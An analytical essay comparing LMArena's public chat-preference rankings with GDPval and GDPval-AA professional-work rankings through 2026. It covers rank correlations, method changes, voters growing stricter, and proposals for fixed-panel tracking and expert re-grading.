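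LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from October 2025, about three weeks after GDPval came out, has five of GDPval's seven models near the top, in the order Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. GDPval's professional graders put Claude first and, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, GPT-5 second. Those two placements determine the graders' order for seven of the ten pairs of models, and the two rankings agree on four of these and disagree on three. Depending on how the graders ranked the other three models, Kendall's tau is between −0.2 and 0.4.

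The two middle comparisons use Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* as it stood on 3 June 2026. It lists each model's release month, so the models released by the end of 2025 can also be compared separately. Ratings on this first version of the test were fairly stable. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1606 points in February, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026), and 1619 in June. Both comparisons use the Arena order from 22 November 2026, which still includes the older models.

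| Date | Work ranking | Shared models | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GDPval, professional graders | 5 | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| Start of 2026 | GDPval-AA, first version | 5 | −0.2 |
| June 2026 | GDPval-AA, first version | 5 | 0 |
| November 2026 | GDPval-AA v2.1 | 6 | −0.4 |

The November value comes from the earlier comparison of six models, which chose its models by a slightly different rule. The strict rule would select Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Neon, Muse Wonder and Claude Opus 5.5. Argon and Neon are outside GDPval-AA's top fifteen, so if Artificial Analysis has rated both, tau for these five models is −0.3 or −0.5.

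The June row is the least complete. It covers Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Muse Spark, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.8, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may belong among the five. Adding it would put tau between −0.33 and −0.07.

These values don't establish a trend. With five models, reversing the order of one pair changes tau by 0.2, which equals the difference between the start of 2026 and June. If the rankings were random, tau would have a standard deviation of about 0.41, so the relationship between the two rankings could be the same in all four rows.

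When GPT-4o and o4-mini are included, the seven GDPval models have a tau between 0.14 and 0.71 in October 2025. Comparing that range with −0.4 would overstate any decline in agreement, because much of the difference would come from those two weak models, which both rankings place low.

Large gaps also existed before 2026. GPT-5.2 had the highest GDPval-AA rating of any model released in 2025, but it was 40th on Arena in April 2026, according to MUFG's *AI Weekly 4 10 Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026). Adding GPT-5.2 to the models compared at the start of 2026 would lower tau from −0.2 to −0.47. Ten of the models that MUFG lists between 23rd and 40th place also have GDPval-AA ratings. The two rankings agree on the order of 22 of the 45 pairs these models form and disagree on 23, which gives a tau of −0.02.

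A different work test can give a different answer. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) tested 20 model configurations on professional spreadsheet work in September. Gemini 4 Argon came first, passing 38.3 per cent of attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 30.3 per cent. Arena also ranks Argon above Opus 5.5, although Argon's result on the spreadsheet test has a standard error of up to 5.8 points.

### Unchanged models in new positions

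The GDPval grades of the five models from October 2025 haven't changed since, so these models can be used to check whether the gap has widened. On Arena's leaderboard of 22 November 2026, Claude Opus 4.1 is 86th, Gemini 2.5 Pro 95th, GPT-5 113th, o3 119th and Grok 4 160th. Since October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 has overtaken Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5 has overtaken o3.

Both changes bring Arena's ranking closer to that of the professional graders. Tau for the same five models rises by 0.4, to between 0.2 and 0.8. This rise is as large as the difference between the highest and lowest exact values in the series, even though there was no new grading and the listed model versions stayed the same. Arena's scores for these models were close in October 2025, with GPT-5 two points behind o3, so new votes or small changes in method could have changed their order.

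Arena and the GDPval rankings have not consistently diverged in which company leads. In October 2025, Gemini led Arena and Claude led GDPval. Claude Opus 4.6 took the lead in GDPval-AA in February 2026, and CodeSOTA's copy of the Arena ranking shows two Claude models tied for first in March. In July, Claude Fable 5 led both Arena's text board and GDPval-AA v2. By November, Google led Arena again while Anthropic led GDPval-AA. A steady drift in public taste would not easily explain why the same company led both rankings for part of the year.

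### Breaks in the measurements

Both rankings changed their methods during this period, so some movement may come from the measurements themselves.

- **January 2026, Arena:** It began applying its vote filters more consistently, including those for low-quality votes and for chats that give away a model's identity. Arena reported minimal changes in rank.
- **May 2026, Arena:** It began counting the blind comparisons that interrupt ordinary chats and added two corrections for bias.
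- **June 2026, GDPval-AA:** Artificial Analysis replaced a single grader, Gemini 3 Pro, with a panel of three models. It also raised the turn limit and moved the anchor.

Moving the anchor doesn't affect tau, because it shifts every rating by the same amount. But new graders can change tau if they prefer different work, and so can a higher turn limit, because it helps models that use the extra turns well.

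Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had ratings on both versions in June. Opus led by 121 points on the first and 107 on the second, which imply win rates of about 67 and 65 per cent. The new method made little difference to this pair, but other pairs could have changed more.

Systems-analysis.ru also found ratings for Opus 4.8 on both scales on Artificial Analysis pages in the same period. Mixing the two scales in one chart would show a sudden decline that never happened.

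Changes to a model's settings can interrupt its record too. On 18 November 2026, Arena listed Gemini 4 Neon at "High" with 1518 points. Four days later, the entry was for "xHigh", with 1512 points. Retired models create a different problem. They receive no new votes, so their scores can change only through other models' results or changes in method.

Expert grades are the weakest part of the series because every row after the first relies on AI models as graders. The last results known to come from professionals are OpenAI's from December 2025.

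### Closely bunched Arena scores

Models with nearly equal Arena scores can swap ranks without any meaningful change in what voters like. On Arena's 22 November board, the models ranked 5th to 15th are within 14 points of each other, which gives the 5th an expected win rate of only 52 per cent against the 15th.

HelloGitHub's *October 2026 LM Ranking* (2026) has Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of Muse Wonder by 1509 to 1507, but by 22 November Muse Wonder led by 1512 to 1507. GDPval-AA ranks Opus 5.5 higher. If the two models had not changed places, tau for the six November models would be −0.27 instead of −0.4.

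Each model's November score has a margin of error of about ±6 points, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 4.3 points. If Muse Wonder's true lead is 5 points, Opus 5.5 would still score higher in about 12 per cent of new vote samples of the same size.

Bunching among the top scores makes the rank gap unstable, but it probably hasn't widened the gap since 2025, because the scores have spread out slightly. The top ten entries on Arena were within 17 points of each other in October 2025, at the start of the series, and within 26 in November 2026.

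### Stricter voters

Voters can also become harder to please. Chen and colleagues studied this by measuring how Arena votes on the same pair of models changed from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only comparisons between models with fixed versions, which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs.

The share of voters who called both answers bad averaged 17.1 per cent across the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all fourteen pairs that received at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

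The authors tested several other explanations:

- **Harder requests:** Controlling for language, subject, difficulty and length of conversation reduced the increase only to 1.57 points a month.
- **New kinds of voters:** The same voters, identified by network address, became stricter by 1.90 points a month.
- **Changes to the website:** The increase continued between updates to the voting page.

Voters who joined later were also stricter from their first recorded vote. This suggests that they had become used to better AI elsewhere, though the data don't record which other systems they used. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make voters stricter in the next.

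Voters' preference between the two answers was much more stable. During 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes had no measurable trend (the 95 per cent interval for the change was −1.9 to 1.9 points). As voters became stricter, they rejected more pairs of answers, but when they chose a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often as before.

Rising standards are therefore unlikely to reorder models, but they can create an apparent gap between public satisfaction and professional grades. An average Arena model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 per cent against an average one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers 19.4 per cent of the time at the start of that period and 20.6 per cent at the end. GDPval compares models with a fixed set of human deliverables, so its win-or-tie rate can rise while public satisfaction stays flat. A chart of the two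 measures would then show a widening gap even if voters and professionals still preferred the same answers.

Stricter voting can also bring scores closer together. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, and Chen and colleagues did the same with "both are bad" votes when they calculated ratings. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner. If 63 per cent of all votes pick a winner, it leads by about 74 points. If that share falls to 49 per cent, its lead shrinks to about 57 points, even though it still wins two thirds of those votes.

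The data end in August 2024, more than a year before the series begins. Voters may have kept getting stricter at the same rate, but nobody has repeated the study with votes from 2025 and 2026.

### Similar models and a single score

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a model's score determines its chances against every opponent. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes by grouping pairs of models according to how closely they were related. They added a multiplier, k, to the usual formula:

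log-odds that A beats B = k × (strength of A − strength of B)

Unrelated models have a k of 1. A larger k means that votes are more one-sided than the difference in scores predicts.

| Relationship | k | A predicted 70% win rate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 | 70% |
| Same company, different generation | 1.12 | 72% |
| Same generation, different size | 1.26 | 74% |
| Different versions of one model | 1.37 | 76% |

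Based on their results against the same other models, for example, Meta's Llama 3 70B should have beaten the smaller Llama 3 8B 60.3 per cent of the time. It actually won 64.7 per cent of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, probably because similar models behave alike in most ways, so voters compare them on the few points where they differ. Differences in voters' taste matter more when the models are unrelated.

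Newer votes from April to July 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24 for versions, 1.15 for sizes and 1.17 for models from the same company. The sample was much smaller, but the result was in the same direction.

This misfit could change a ranking because a single score has to fit a model's results against both related models and other opponents. If a company adds several related models, the score can shift even though no voter has changed their mind. But Bakshi and colleagues found that correcting for relatedness barely changed the leaderboard's order.

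The effect on the rank gap is probably small. Claude Opus 4.6's 21-point lead over Opus 4.8 implies a 53 per cent win rate. If the two count as versions of one model, a multiplier of 1.37 would raise that rate only to 54 per cent.

### Tracking a fixed panel of models

A better indicator would track the same models over time. It could start with about 20 models from different companies, including some weaker ones, and their exact versions would have to stay available. Every quarter, Arena's voters would compare the models' chat answers, and professionals would grade the models' work.

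Companies eventually withdraw old models, so the panel would need occasional replacements. The old and new panels should run together for at least one quarter to show how much of a change came from the new membership.

Keeping the models fixed also helps correct for voters' rising standards. Chen and colleagues used some model pairs to estimate monthly changes in voters' strictness, then subtracted those changes from the results for other pairs. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Showing voters some of the same saved answers each quarter would control for rising standards more tightly, because the requests would stay fixed too.

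The settings have to match as well. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared systems through the programming interfaces developers use and through chat apps. Across nine benchmarks, the average rank correlation between the two was only 0.52, ranging from 0.07 on a test of school mathematics to 0.96 on two tests of factual accuracy.

GDPval-AA shows similar differences. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1452 in Artificial Analysis' own software but 1319 in Anthropic's paid app, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 1184 in the same software but 972 in Google's app. If an indicator used the app for one ranking and the programming interface for the other, a change in software could look like a change in preferences.

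Researchers could also match the subject matter more closely by comparing professional grades on software tasks with Arena's software and IT board, which has more than 3 million votes. The comparison would still be between chat answers and deliverables.

To get an error margin for the correlation, researchers would repeatedly draw random samples from the existing votes and work tasks, recalculate both sets of scores, and record the correlation each time. The middle 95 per cent of these correlations gives the margin. They should sample whole tasks rather than individual grades, because grades of the same task are not independent. To measure a change between two quarters, they should calculate both quarters' correlations from the same sample of tasks and record the difference each time.

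Arena's public dataset contains its historical leaderboards and their publication dates, so the public-preference side of this work could begin with past data. No matching history of professional grades exists.

### Correcting for unreliable scores

Even a fixed panel can produce a misleading trend if one ranking becomes noisier. Random errors pull a correlation towards zero, so a standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two rankings' reliabilities multiplied together:

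corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of Arena × reliability of work grades)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. One way to estimate it is to split the votes or tasks into random halves, score the models on each half and correlate the two sets of scores. If the correlation is h, the estimated reliability of the full set is 2h / (1 + h). A correlation of 0.82 gives an estimated reliability of 0.90.

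The formula applies to ordinary correlations between scores, not to Kendall's tau. This invented example follows one panel for a year:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Observed correlation | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Reliability of Arena scores | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Reliability of work grades | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Corrected correlation | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The observed correlation falls by 0.10, but nearly all of the decline comes from noisier Arena scores. There is almost no sign in the corrected figures that the gap has widened.

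For the six leading models in November 2026, the published error margins imply reliabilities of about 0.93 for Arena scores and 0.95 for GDPval-AA scores. The correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.71, and correcting for unreliability changes it only to −0.76. Noise therefore doesn't explain the overall disagreement between the two evaluations on these six models.

The result depends on the spread of the scores. Without Carbon and Kimi, the other four models are within 10 points of each other on Arena, and the reliability of their scores falls to about 0.54, which means roughly half of the variation among them could be noise.

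The correction can't remove an error that affects both halves of the data, such as testing a model at the wrong setting. The choice of opponent can also affect a ranking without adding random noise. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), a model judge compared every other model with one chosen opponent. The resulting rankings had an average tau of 0.48 with Arena's, but tau was 0.43 when the opponent was Athene V2 Chat and 0.58 when it was Qwen3 32B.

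### Re-grading Arena answers each quarter

A more direct method would be to have experts judge a random sample of the answers that Arena's voters have already compared, so that only the judges differ.

Arena could sample 600 comparisons each quarter and have two experts in the relevant subject judge each one. The experts would not see the models' names or the original vote, and they would have time to check facts. At half an hour each, the 1,200 verdicts would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks for one person.

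Evaluating a fixed panel of models would take much more work. The original GDPval design takes about a year of professional time per model. Even with one attempt and one grader per task, evaluating one model would take about six weeks of work, and each evaluation of a 20-model panel would take more than two years of work.

If experts disagreed with 25% of the public votes across 600 comparisons, the margin of error would be about ±3.5 percentage points. For a change between two quarters, it would be about ±5 points, so the method could detect a large shift quickly but would need several quarters to detect a slow one.

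The raw disagreement rate could still rise without any drift in values. As models improve, more comparisons will involve two good answers, and even experts will agree less often about which is better. The useful figure is the difference between expert–expert agreement and expert–public agreement on the same answers:

| | Experts agree with each other | Experts agree with public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
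| First quarter | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| A year later | 73% | 68% | 5 points |

In this invented example, experts and the public disagree more often after a year, but experts also disagree more with each other. The difference between the two disagreement rates stays at 5 points, so there is no reason here to think that public taste has moved away from expert judgement. Experts' standards may also change, so each quarter's grading should include some answers that experts have graded before.

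Bakshi and colleagues used a public Arena dataset of 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. The dataset includes both answers to each request, so experts could grade a sample of those answers as a baseline, alongside recent ones.

Re-grading chat answers would measure changes in the gap between public and expert verdicts more directly than a rank correlation can. To find out whether a model that wins in chat is becoming worse at professional work, professionals would still have to grade finished deliverables from a fixed group of models.
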